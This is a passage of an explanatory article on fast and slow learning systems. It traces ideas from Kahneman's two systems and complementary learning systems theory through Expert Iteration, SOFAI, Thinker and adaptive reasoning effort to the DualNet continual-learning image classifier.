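# Fast and Slow Learning Systems in Artificial Agents: From Kahneman's Two Systems to DualNet and Reinforcement Learning

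## Two meanings of fast and slow

Many designs for artificial agents divide the agent into a fast part and a slow part. An agent here is a program that takes in observations and produces actions or answers, such as a game player, a robot controller or a language model. In some designs, the fast part is a neural network that quickly proposes a move, and the slow part is a search through the consequences. In others, both parts learn, but one changes a great deal after a few examples while the other changes gradually over a long training run.

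Researchers use "fast" and "slow" for both arrangements, usually borrowing the words from one of two theories about people. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted quick, automatic judgement with slow, effortful reasoning. Complementary learning systems (CLS) theory concerns the hippocampus and the neocortex, two parts of the brain that learn at different speeds. Some researchers borrow from both. DualNet, an image classifier built from a fast and a slow network, follows CLS in its design, while the title of the paper that introduced it echoes Kahneman's best-known book.

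### Kahneman's two systems

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Almost everyone first thinks of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Kahneman (2003) reports in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got this wrong when his colleague Shane Frederick asked them.

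The ten-cent answer comes from what Kahneman calls System 1, which is quick, automatic and associative and takes no effort. Checking the sum requires System 2, which is slower, works step by step and needs deliberate attention. The neutral labels come from Keith Stanovich and Richard West. Effort is the best guide to which system a task belongs to, because effortful tasks interfere with each other. A driver can chat on an empty road but shouldn't try to multiply 17 by 24 while turning across heavy traffic. For the same reason, Kahneman expects more people to fail the bat-and-ball puzzle if they must keep a list of words in mind as they answer.

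In Kahneman's account, System 1 runs all the time and supplies impressions and impulses. System 2 accepts most of them with little change and steps in when a problem is hard or an error looks likely. In *Of 2 Minds*, a chapter from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he calls the two systems "fictitious characters". Neither is located in any one part of the brain, and a sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" is shorthand that describes mental arithmetic but does not explain it. Some psychologists doubt that thinking divides this neatly.

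### Complementary learning systems

CLS theory began with the question of why the brain does not store new memories directly in the neocortex, its folded outer sheet. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, wipes out recent memories but spares old ones, which suggests that lasting knowledge ends up in the neocortex. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) looked for the answer in the behaviour of artificial neural networks.

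Such a network passes activity from unit to unit through connections of different strengths, called weights. It learns by adjusting the weights to bring its output closer to the correct one. All its knowledge is stored in the same weights. This has both good and bad consequences, which can be seen in a small network that David Rumelhart designed to learn facts about living things. Given the input "robin can", the network should switch on the output units for "grow", "move" and "fly".

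McClelland and colleagues trained this network on 500 passes through its facts. After 25 passes, its internal pattern for "oak" was closer to "canary" than to "pine". By pass 200 plants and animals had separated, and by pass 500 the trees, flowers, birds and fish had formed separate groups, though no one had labelled them as similar. The experimenters then added "sparrow" and taught the network only what kind of thing a sparrow is, mixed in with the old facts. The network developed a pattern for "sparrow" close to those for "robin" and "canary". Because the patterns overlapped, it also answered correctly about what sparrows have and can do, where the facts about robins and canaries were the same.

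The same overlap causes trouble when the network must learn something new quickly. McClelland and colleagues next taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. They used the same learning rate in two conditions, one that repeated the penguin facts alone and one that interleaved them with everything the network had already learned. The network learned the penguin facts much sooner when trained on them alone, but it also came to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. With interleaving, it learned about penguins slowly and lost almost none of its earlier learning.

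An earlier experiment by McCloskey and Cohen (1989) gave a starker result. When people learn a list of word pairs (such as locomotive–dishtowel) and then a second list with the same first words (locomotive–banana), they forget some of the first list but still recall more than half of it once they have mastered the second. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot almost all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right. They called this effect catastrophic interference. Machine learning researchers usually call it catastrophic forgetting, meaning the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

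Interleaving is half of the remedy, and small steps are the other half. McClelland and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple learning rule for the weight *w* between two units with activities *a*₁ and *a*₂:

change in *w* = ε × (*a*₁*a*₂ − *w*)

The learning rate ε is a number between 0 and 1. The rule makes *w* a running average of how strongly the two units are active together. Suppose both are fully active on a random half of occasions and at least one is silent on the rest, so the correct weight is 0.5. With ε = 1, the weight copies the latest event, so it jumps between 0 and 1 and is always wrong by 0.5. With ε = 0.1, its typical error once it has settled is about 0.11, and with ε = 0.01 it is about 0.035. The error falls because each event is a noisy sample, and a lower learning rate averages over more of them.

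Small steps also help in networks with several layers. The best change to one weight depends on the current values of all the others, so large simultaneous changes can undo each other and make the weights swing back and forth. But small steps alone do not prevent forgetting. If the network sees only penguins for long enough, the small changes add up and it still learns that birds cannot fly.

A learner of this kind also cannot act on a single event. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place from then on, without needing another encounter. In CLS theory, the hippocampus makes this possible by giving each experience its own sparse pattern, in which few neurons are active. The patterns differ even when the experiences are alike, so large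 changes to the connections within one pattern hardly disturb the others. When part of the experience recurs, such as the sight of the watering hole, the strengthened connections reactivate the rest of the pattern, including the memory of the lion.

Storing everything this way would not work, because the hippocampus has limited capacity and patterns with no overlap discard whatever the experiences have in common. Making the patterns in a single network sparser runs into the same problem, since the network forgets less but also loses much of its ability to generalise. Using two stores avoids this trade-off, provided that knowledge can pass from one to the other.

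Through replay, the neocortex gradually learns what the hippocampus has stored. During rest, sleep or reminiscence, the hippocampus reactivates stored patterns, and its return connections recreate the matching activity in the neocortex, where each repetition shifts the weights slightly. Recordings from resting and sleeping rodents show patterns from recent experience recurring in the hippocampus. Because replayed events alternate with other memories and ongoing experience, the neocortex receives the kind of interleaved training that the network needed in the penguin simulation. McClelland and colleagues therefore describe the hippocampus as the "teacher" of the neocortex as well as a store. Davis and Gaskell (2009) point out in *A complementary systems account of word learning* that a new fact goes to both systems at once, without first being assigned to one or the other, and that the neocortex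 changes less.

Kumaran and colleagues revised the theory in two ways that matter for machines. They proposed that replay favours surprising or rewarding events instead of sampling the past faithfully. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one vicious one, for example, needs to learn more from the vicious dog than from any of the friendly ones. They also withdrew the claim that the neocortex is inherently slow. In newer simulations, the living-things network quickly learned about a new bird that flies, as known birds do, without disrupting what it already knew. It took much longer to learn about a new bird that swims and cannot fly, and needed interleaving to do so. The learning rate was equally small in both cases, so how quickly a network learns depends on what it already knows as well as on its learning rate.

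### Time to answer and rate of change

| | Kahneman's two systems | Complementary learning systems |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a person reaches an answer | How a brain takes in new experience and keeps old knowledge |
| Fast part | System 1: automatic, effortless judgement | Hippocampus: stores single experiences |
| Slow part | System 2: effortful, step-by-step reasoning | Neocortex: builds up general structure |
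| What "speed" measures | Time and effort per answer | Amount of learning per experience |
| Traffic between the parts | System 1 suggests, System 2 accepts or overrides | The hippocampus replays, the neocortex gradually absorbs |
| Typical failure | A plausible error that nobody checks | New learning that destroys old learning |

Speed in Kahneman's account is how quickly a system answers, while in CLS it is how quickly a system changes. Skilled people can answer quickly even when the skill was slow to learn. One of Kahneman's examples of System 1 is the chess master who walks past a game and announces "white mates in three" without stopping. In a 2004 lecture at the US National Institutes of Health, he said that this skill takes an average of 10,000 hours of play to develop. McManus's report of that lecture, *Intuition vs. Reason*, includes both "fast" and "slow-learning" in Kahneman's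 list of the features of intuition. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Was I Thinking?*, an account of the same lecture, expert intuition requires rapid and unambiguous feedback as well as long practice. Without that feedback, people tend to gain confidence but little accuracy.

The chess master's knowledge is fast in Kahneman's sense and slow in the CLS sense. It accumulates like the knowledge CLS assigns to the neocortex, although Kahneman doesn't assign System 1 to any brain region. The opposite combination is also common. A visitor to Britain who is used to driving on the right can learn from one sentence that the British drive on the left, but following that rule takes continuous effort until the old habit fades.

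An artificial agent can therefore have either division without the other. A program that pairs a quick network with a slow search may have only one part that learns. A program with a fast and a slow learner may pass every input through both and answer as quickly as a single network would. So even if extra search improves a program's answers, the program may not retain them, and a method that prevents forgetting may not necessarily improve reasoning.

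### Learning from a changing stream

Standard neural network training avoids the penguin problem by shuffling. The whole dataset is available from the start, so every stretch of training can include a mix of all the data. Continual learning is harder because data or tasks arrive in a stream that changes over time, and the learner cannot retrain on everything it has seen. A household robot, for example, might learn one kitchen this month and another the next. The moment the task changes is called a task boundary. Some methods must be given a signal when this happens, which is easy to provide in a laboratory test but often impossible in a real home.

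A continual learner needs stability, meaning that it keeps what it has learned, and plasticity, meaning that it can still learn more. Improving one often worsens the other, a conflict that Davis and Gaskell, like many others, call the stability–plasticity dilemma. The running-average rule shows a simple form of it. Suppose the two units from the earlier example start to be active together nine times in ten, so that the correct weight moves from 0.5 to 0.9. On average, the weight with ε = 0.1 closes half the gap in about seven events. The weight with ε = 0.01 was far steadier before the change, but it takes about 69 events to do the same. An agent that kept both weights would have one estimate that adjusts quickly and one that stays steady. This is the simplest case for building a fast learner and a slow learner into the same agent, but it leaves open how the agent should combine the two,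 and keeping two weights does not reduce the overlap that caused forgetting in the penguin experiment.

Engineers also use a simpler form of replay than the brain's. A program stores some past examples in a memory called a buffer and mixes them with new ones as it trains. Kumaran and colleagues consider replay critical to the success of the Deep Q-Network, a program that learned to play a wide range of Atari video games at a human level. Like the hippocampus in CLS, a buffer records single experiences immediately and keeps them separate. But a buffer is only a list and doesn't learn, so replay can help an agent that has a single learning network.

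### Policies, values and errors

The Deep Q-Network is an example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, numbers that score the results of its actions. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, that is, in each situation it can be in. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards. Most methods count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

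return = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state, if it follows its policy afterwards.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects an agent's value estimates after every step, rather than waiting until the end of an episode to add up the rewards. For example, suppose a delivery robot estimates the value of a corridor at 2 and the value of the lobby at 5. It moves from the corridor into the lobby and receives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the target for the corridor's value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The TD error is the difference between this target and the old estimate, 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way to the target, so the corridor's value becomes 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35.

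This is the same running average, except that the target of 5.5 includes another estimate, the lobby's 5, which may be wrong and will change as the robot learns. The target also depends on the policy, so the correct values change when the robot starts to behave differently. A reinforcement learner therefore faces something like a changing stream of data even when its environment stays the same.

A learning rate of 0.8 would have raised the corridor's value from 2 to 4.8 in that one step. This would save the robot many trips if the reward of 1 was typical and the lobby really is worth 5, but if the reward was a fluke, the estimate would include most of the resulting error. The robot takes the same time to look up a value of 4.8 as a value of 2.35.

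## The view that the division is between quick judgement and deliberate search

Chess programs have had a quick part and a slow part since the earliest designs. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes a 1952 paper in which Alan Turing combined a slow search function, which looks ahead through moves and replies, with a quick evaluation function, which gives each position a score. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts. Its programmers based much of the evaluation function on their own knowledge of chess, so a long search in one game did not improve the program's evaluation of positions in the next.

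Researchers who start from Kahneman want an agent whose quick judgement improves through its own deliberation. They argue that an agent makes a great many decisions, most of them easy or familiar, and that a careful search at every one would waste time that the hard ones need. A policy network, which takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action, can choose in a single pass, but it bases its choice on resemblance to the states it trained on. A search works out what follows from this particular state, so it can find a strong move to which the network gives a low probability.

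Search is difficult because there are so many possible sequences of moves. A nine-by-nine board offers 81 first moves, 80 replies and 79 answers to those, which makes 511,920 sequences of three moves. On this view, search needs quick judgement to select which sequences to examine, and quick judgement can improve only by learning from better moves than its own, which search provides.

### Expert Iteration

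Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned that exchange into a training method called Expert Iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. Black tries to connect the north edge to the south edge with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect west to east. The method calls the policy network the apprentice and the tree search the expert. Each round goes as follows:

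1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a collection of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it favours.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's preferences.
4. The new apprentice goes into the expert, where it guides the next round of searches.

The expert is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of simulated games from the current position. It keeps a tree of the positions it has met so far. Within the tree, each simulation takes the move with the highest score. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, finishes the game with random moves and records the result for every move along the path. In the basic version, a move's score is

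score = *r*/*n* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of simulations that have tried the move, *r* is the sum of their results, *N* is the number that have visited the position and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the search has seldom tried. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move it tried most often.

Anthony and colleagues first tested how much of this a network could learn. They trained one apprentice network to predict the move that the search chose, and another to predict the share of simulations that the search gave each move. If the search spent 5,100 simulations on one move and 4,900 on another, the first network was taught that the second move was wrong, while the other network was taught that it was nearly as good. After training on 100,000 positions, the two networks had similar error rates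 in predicting the chosen move, at 47.0% and 47.7%. Yet the network trained on the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games.) It gained another 120 points after training on three more batches of 100,000 positions. It then played as well as the search it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games with one pass through the network per move against the search's 10,000 simulations.

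The next step was to put the network inside the search. Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to each move's score:

bonus = 100 × *p* / (*n* + 1)

Here *p* is the probability that the apprentice assigns to the move. For a move with *p* = 0.3, the bonus is 3 after nine simulations, 0.3 after 99 and 0.01 after 2,999. The apprentice therefore guides the early simulations, but their results gradually outweigh the bonus. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one, although running the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations without a network helped far less, producing a win rate of 56%.

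The apprentice can now improve further by imitating this stronger search. The gap between the two limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round, and how much of that gap it closes depends on how well it imitates the search.

To see whether the search was necessary, Anthony and colleagues compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, a standard method without look-ahead that makes a network's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Both started from the same network. For the same number of network evaluations, Expert Iteration produced stronger players, and its five training runs differed little. Anthony and colleagues think this is probably because search covers several replies to each move, so the apprentice does not learn tricks that work only against its current opponent. In a longer run, in which the network also learned to estimate who would win, late apprentices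 playing without search comfortably outperformed early experts that used it.

The final agent played MoHex 1.0, from a family of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-made theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves, whereas the agent had started with only the rules. The agent won 75.3% of games when both programs used 10,000 simulations a move and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. It still won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds a move, more than six times as long as the agent took. The stronger MoHex 2.0 was not available for the match.

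### AlphaZero and the limits of intuition

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Anthony and colleagues estimate that its training took about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs. AlphaGo Zero also adopted each new expert only if it beat the old one, a check that would have required too much computation in the Hex experiments. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi. Its network learns to predict both the search's move probabilities and the winner of the game, and the search uses both predictions.

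Later results in *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) give some idea of how far intuition can replace search. Networks from the start, middle and end of one training run on Hex each played with and without a tree search of 800 simulations a move. Search added 481 Elo points to the early network, 244 to the middle one and 171 to the last. Each network had its own tournament, so the Elo scales are only roughly comparable. Still, the pattern suggests the network learned much of what search could add, but not all of it.

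Using a weaker search as the expert, one whose simulations did not improve as the search progressed, also produced weaker apprentices. The disadvantage grew over the run because each poor expert trained a poorer successor.

The same paper introduced policy gradient search, which makes reasoning and learning hard to separate. The method copies the network at the start of a game and trains part of the copy on simulations from the current position, rather than building a tree. The next game starts from the original network. Deliberation is therefore a form of rapid, temporary learning, and the part of the system that answers slowly is also the part that changes quickly. An agent trained with this search beat MoHex 2.0 on the nine-by-nine board.

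### Model-free and model-based control

Hex suits this approach because the agent knows the rules and can simulate any move exactly. In reinforcement learning, a model is whatever an agent uses to predict the next state and reward. A model-based agent plans with one, while a model-free agent acts on stored values or preferences without predicting what comes next. The delivery robot that raised its estimate for the corridor from 2 to 2.35 was model-free, since it stored a number for the corridor and nothing about where it leads.

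Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, illustrate the difference with the journey home from work. Someone who takes the same route every day can follow it from habit. If their partner asks them to buy toilet paper on the way, they have to suppress the habit and plan a route past the shop. Similarly, if a road is blocked, a planner can change one fact on its map and work out a new route at once, while a model-free agent must relearn its stored values through experience. Kool and colleagues write that, for model-free methods, "learning is slow but deciding is fast". Model-based methods usually need fewer examples and more time per decision, provided the model itself is easy to learn.

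An agent that can both follow habit and plan can weigh the accuracy of planning against the time it takes. Suppose a robot earns 8 units of reward on one kind of errand by habit and 9 by planning, but planning takes time that it could have used to earn 2 elsewhere. The robot should follow habit, because planning gains 1 unit and loses 2. If all the rewards on the errand become five times as large, planning gains 5 units and still loses 2, so the robot should plan.

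People seem to make a similar calculation. Kool and colleagues designed a game in which two starting screens led to the same two places, where the rewards changed slowly. A planner who finds a good reward from one screen will also head for it from the other, but a model-free learner has to discover it separately from each. This difference let the experimenters estimate how much each player planned. They multiplied the rewards by five on randomly chosen rounds, and the players planned more on those rounds. In an older version of the game, in which planning earns no more than habit, higher stakes made no difference. The players were apparently responding to what planning could earn them, since simply trying harder for more money would have affected both games.

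This result counts against the well-known proposal that the brain follows whichever system is less uncertain about the value of an action, because raising the stakes doesn't change how uncertain either system is. A cost-benefit rule also has a problem. To calculate exactly what planning would gain, an agent may have to do much of the planning first, and deciding whether that calculation is worthwhile requires another calculation. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain avoids this regress by learning from experience how much reward each mode tends to bring in a given kind of task, then subtracting a penalty for the effort of planning, which would make the choice between habit and planning a kind of habit itself.

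The two systems can also cooperate. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent uses spare time to simulate experiences from its model, and a model-free learner trains on them as if they were real. Later decisions can then be both quick and good, and the agent needs less real-world experience. Expert Iteration also uses its slow part to train its fast part, but the fast part learns from a search's preferences among moves instead of from simulated experiences. Dyna depends on accurate simulations. For example, a delivery robot whose outdated map omits a wall would practise routes that the wall blocks.

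### Controllers that choose between solvers

Several research groups use a separate component to choose between modes. SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), described in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini, Loreggia and colleagues, 2025), has a "metacognitive" controller, named after people's ability to monitor their own thinking. Every problem goes first to a fast solver, which uses past experience to produce an answer and a confidence level. The controller accepts the answer if it looks good enough, given that confidence and the solver's past performance, or if there is no time for anything else.

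Otherwise, if only a fully correct answer will do, the controller calls a slow solver. If a partly correct answer has some value, it first makes a more careful comparison and calls the slow solver only when the expected gain outweighs the extra time. Between problems, the controller can also rework earlier ones with the slow solver alone. If that would have given better results, it uses the slow solver more often from then on.

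In one test, SOFAI had to cross a grid to an unknown goal, with penalties for breaking rules that it also had to discover. Over 500 journeys on each of ten grids, its average score was −156, compared with −208 for the slow solver alone and −622 for the fast one. However, its routes were longer on average than the slow solver's, and it took nearly four times as long as the fast solver, so the averages don't support Fabiano and colleagues' claim that SOFAI did better than either solver on every measure. SOFAI alternated between the solvers for about 150 journeys and then relied mostly on the fast one, which could by then draw on a large record of earlier journeys, including moves that the slow solver had found.

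A second test used 600 planning problems from six families, such as stacking blocks and the Tower of Hanoi. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model trained on planning problems. The slow solver was either Fast Downward or LPG, both conventional search programs.

| Planner | Average time | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.2 s | 71% | 68% |
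| Fast Downward alone | 17.1 s | 76% | 76% |
| LPG alone | 0.7 s | 100% | 46% |
| SOFAI with Fast Downward | 8.7 s | 84% | 81% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 s | 100% | 76% |

The combinations found more of the shortest plans than their slow solvers did alone. But LPG, one of the slow solvers, was on average three times as fast as the language model. Fast Downward was even faster on four of the six families, taking about a tenth of a second or less. Its average time is high because it often reached the 60-second limit on the other two. In SOFAI, "fast" and "slow" therefore indicate whether a method uses a learned response or explicit search more reliably than they indicate how long it takes.

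Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, changed the design to give the fast solver several chances. A language model proposes an answer, a checker lists the errors and the model tries again. If it still fails after a set number of attempts, or stops improving, the problem goes to a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. One task was to colour the 25 points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points shared a colour. The combined system solved 42% of these problems, and the reasoning model alone 2%. In repairing faulty programs, the combined system solved 70% of the Python problems and 73% of the C++ problems, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model.

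It is unclear how much of these gains came from switching, because the reasoning model on its own got no feedback, whereas the fast model could make up to 15 attempts and was told after each one which connections clashed or which test its program had failed. Much of the advantage may come from having a dependable checker, which many real tasks lack. Passing the failed attempts to the reasoning model improved its results on faulty programs but worsened them on colouring. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect this is because a bug usually needs a local repair, while a bad colouring may need a fresh start.

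In a conversation, a slow solver also makes the user wait. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) addresses this by letting the two parts work at the same time. A Talker chats with the user while a Reasoner makes plans, looks things up and records the user's goals, habits and difficulties in a shared memory. The Talker can reply at once using the latest version of that record, though that version may be out of date.

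In a trial of the system as a sleep coach, a user asked for a plan to deal with bedroom noise and light. The record still showed the conversation in its opening phase, so the Talker improvised a generic plan. Christakopoulou and colleagues call this failure a snap judgement. By the next turn the record showed the planning phase, so the Talker had to wait while the Reasoner supplied a more detailed step with links to videos. The evidence consists of sample conversations like this one, with no measurements of speed or quality. The Talker and the Reasoner used the same language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, but differed in their instructions, tools and time.

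An earlier design, *DUMA* (2023), lets the fast part decide when to deliberate. When its "fast mind" detects a difficult question, such as one in mathematics, it calls a "slow mind" and then writes the reply from the results. This saves a separate controller, but the fast mind may not call the slow one when a question looks easier than it is, as the bat-and-ball puzzle does.

### Training one model in both modes

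*Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) brings the loop of Expert Iteration closer to language models. It divides each question into four stages and uses reinforcement learning to train a single model on all of them. The limits below are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

| Stage | Token limit | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast thinking | 1,000 | A correct answer |
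| Verification | 6,000 | A correct verdict, yes or no, on the fast answer |
| Slow thinking | 6,000 | A correct second answer |
| Summary | 1,000 | A concise solution that reaches the same answer and resembles what the model would write in fast mode |

In ordinary training of this kind, a correct final answer rewards everything the model wrote, including false starts and needless checks. In Thinker, each reward applies only to its own stage. The verification reward also discourages the model from giving the same verdict every time. If 25% of recent fast answers were correct, the model receives 0.75 for recognising a correct answer and 0.25 for recognising a wrong one. A model that always says yes or always says no then averages about 0.19 (0.25 × 0.75), half the average for perfect verdicts.

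During training, the model starts slow thinking only if its fast answer was wrong, and writes the summary only if its second answer was right. The summary has much the same purpose as the apprentice's lessons in Hex, since it turns a long successful search into a short response to the original question. In use, the model has no answer key, so it relies on its own verdict on the fast answer to determine whether to think again, and it skips the summary.

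Chung and colleagues compared Thinker with ordinary question-and-answer training on a set of mostly mathematical tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 27.3% with Thinker and 25.6% with ordinary training. For a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, the averages were 51.0% and 45.9%. With fast thinking alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.2% using fewer than 1,000 tokens, nearly matching ordinary training.

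An earlier version of the paper, with slightly different headline figures, reports two experiments on how the modes affect each other. In the first, Chung and colleagues kept the fully trained reasoning model for the later stages but took its fast answers from the model as it was before training. Final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3%. When the fast answers came from an early point in training, final accuracy was still 49.2%, even though only 28.9% of those fast answers were right. Slow thinking could recover from ordinary mistakes but not from a very poor start. In the second, they trained the Qwen model without the summary stage. Its fast accuracy was 24.8% instead of 26.8%, while its final accuracy hardly changed, which fits the idea that summaries pass the benefits of slow thinking to the fast mode.

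The gains are modest, and both models were small, with only 1.5 billion parameters each. Training with Thinker also tended to produce longer responses than ordinary training, partly because the models checked the same answer repeatedly, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

### How current models decide how long to think

Companies that sell language models have moved from switching between two models towards varying the amount of reasoning within one. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, OpenAI described it as a fast model, a deeper reasoning model, and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the request and on explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". The router continued to learn from measured correctness and signals such as users switching models by hand. OpenAI already planned to combine the two abilities in a single model.

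Anthropic's 2026 models assess each request and decide whether to think and for how long, according to *Steering thinking*, the company's guide for developers. This adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and developers can no longer set a fixed number of thinking tokens. They choose an effort level instead. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at a higher level, the model reasons for longer, reads more files, runs more checks and gets further through a task before it consults the user. OpenAI also reports how the performance of GPT-5.6 changes with "reasoning effort".

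This resembles the cost-benefit rule. The user's choice of effort level in effect sets how much benefit further thinking must bring to be worthwhile, and the model estimates how much thinking a particular request needs. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to use that time to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before they answer. The same network produces the reasoning and the reply, so "slow" here means more passes through one set of weights.

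AWS, which sells access to Claude, says in its guide *Adaptive thinking* that this method reliably performs better than a fixed thinking budget. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*. They estimated difficulty while a model was reasoning, then sped it up on easy steps and slowed it down on hard ones. Average accuracy rose by 1.3% and the number of tokens fell by 8.6%, with no further training.

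### Turning search into habit

The Talker-Reasoner agent and the language-model version of SOFAI do not change their networks' weights, so they can only carry information forward in a stored record. Expert Iteration and Thinker learn in the full sense, because they change the weights by training the network on what deliberation found, which improves its later quick answers. In Hex, Expert Iteration's apprentice network learned to match a search of 10,000 simulations.

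The division between quick judgement and deliberate search does not determine whether the network will keep what it learned, and the people who built these systems do not claim that it does. In the basic form of Expert Iteration, each round discards the previous positions and trains a new apprentice from scratch on the latest ones. Anthony and colleagues also tried an online form that carries positions over from round to round, and it did substantially better. Keeping every position seemed to work slightly better than keeping only the most recent 243,000. All these versions had the same fast and slow parts. Earlier lessons were preserved because they stayed in the training data, much as interleaving preserved the old facts in the penguin experiment.

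Hex is also an easy test, because its rules never change and the expert can generate new training data at any time. If the same network were then trained only on searches from a second game, it might learn that game very efficiently, but the training would still change weights that its Hex play depends on. A tree search given the rules of Hex could still play reasonably well without the network, but the network's own first choice of move would probably be much worse than before.

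## DualNet and the case for two separate learners

Unlike Expert Iteration in Hex, a program that learns from a stream of photographs cannot generate more training data. Unless it stores every image, it has to replay a small sample of earlier ones. DualNet is an image classifier designed for this situation. One of its networks learns general features, the other learns the current task, and both keep learning as new images arrive.

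### Why one network might not be enough

Pham, Liu and Hoi (2021), who introduced the design in *DualNet*, argue that earlier methods based on CLS theory relied too heavily on one network. Those methods stored past examples for replay, but a single network had to learn both the specifics of each task and the knowledge that tasks share, and it learned both from labels. Training repeatedly on a few labelled images can lead to overfitting, in which a network's features fit the stored images closely but work poorly on others.

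Suppose the memory contains ten photographs of buses and ten of lorries, and most of the buses are red. A network can separate the two groups largely by colour, without learning much about shape. It will then misclassify green buses, and its colour feature may not help much in a later task, such as telling birds apart.

Earlier studies had found that features learned without labels are often less prone to being forgotten, so Pham and colleagues turned to self-supervised learning, which learns such features by, for example, matching two altered views of one image. If the alterations include changes of colour, the learner cannot rely on redness to match two views of a bus. Researchers mostly used self-supervised learning for pretraining, a long first stage on a large dataset. DualNet uses it during the stream, with the same small memory that replay uses.

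### The slow learner

DualNet's slow learner is a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. It has four main blocks, each of which outputs features, numbers that measure how strongly certain patterns appear in each part of the image. To train it, the program draws a batch of images from the memory and alters each one twice at random by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it. The network should produce the same features for both versions. The Barlow Twins loss measures how far it falls short:

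loss = Σᵢ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ²

Here *C*ᵢⱼ is the correlation, across the batch, between feature *i* in the first versions of the images and feature *j* in the second versions. The first term is zero when every feature responds identically to both versions of each image. A network could achieve that by making all its features copies of one reliable feature, so the second term penalises any correlation between different features.

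If a network has two features, whose correlations with themselves are 0.9 and 0.8 and with each other 0.5, the first sum is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The second sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which Pham and colleagues multiply by λ = 0.002 to get 0.001. They use such a small weight because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. With 500 features, the first sum has 500 entries and the second has 249,500, so a λ of 0.002 gives the two sums about equal importance.

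The images in the memory change as new ones replace old ones, so the slow learner has to make use of them fairly quickly. DualNet trains it with a method called Look-ahead. The program copies the slow learner's weights, trains the copy for several steps and then moves the original part of the way towards it:

new weight = old weight + β × (copy's weight − old weight)

These experiments used β = 0.5, so if a weight starts at 1.0 and the copy takes it to 1.4, the original moves to 1.2. This is the running-average rule again, so the slow learner has its own quick and steady sets of weights. On miniImageNet, one of the two test datasets, the copy's learning rate was 0.0003, a hundredth of the fast learner's 0.03. Despite this lower rate, the slow learner in principle trains all the time in the background, even when no labelled images are arriving.

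### The fast learner

The fast learner is a much smaller network, with one layer for each of the slow learner's four blocks. It increases the total number of weights by about 20%. Each layer outputs multipliers that rescale the slow learner's features, one for every number in the corresponding block's output. The first layer takes the image as input, and each later layer takes the previous layer's rescaled features. A classifier then uses the final rescaled features to choose a class.

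In the preprint of October 2021, Pham and colleagues give the rescaling as

*h*′ = *h* × *m* / ‖*m*‖²

where *h* is the slow learner's output, *m* is the set of multipliers, × multiplies them element by element and ‖*m*‖² is the sum of the squared multipliers. If *h* = (2, 1) and *m* = (1, 2), the product is (2, 2) and ‖*m*‖² is 1 + 4 = 5, so *h*′ = (0.4, 0.4). The slow learner's first feature was twice as strong as its second, and after rescaling they count equally.

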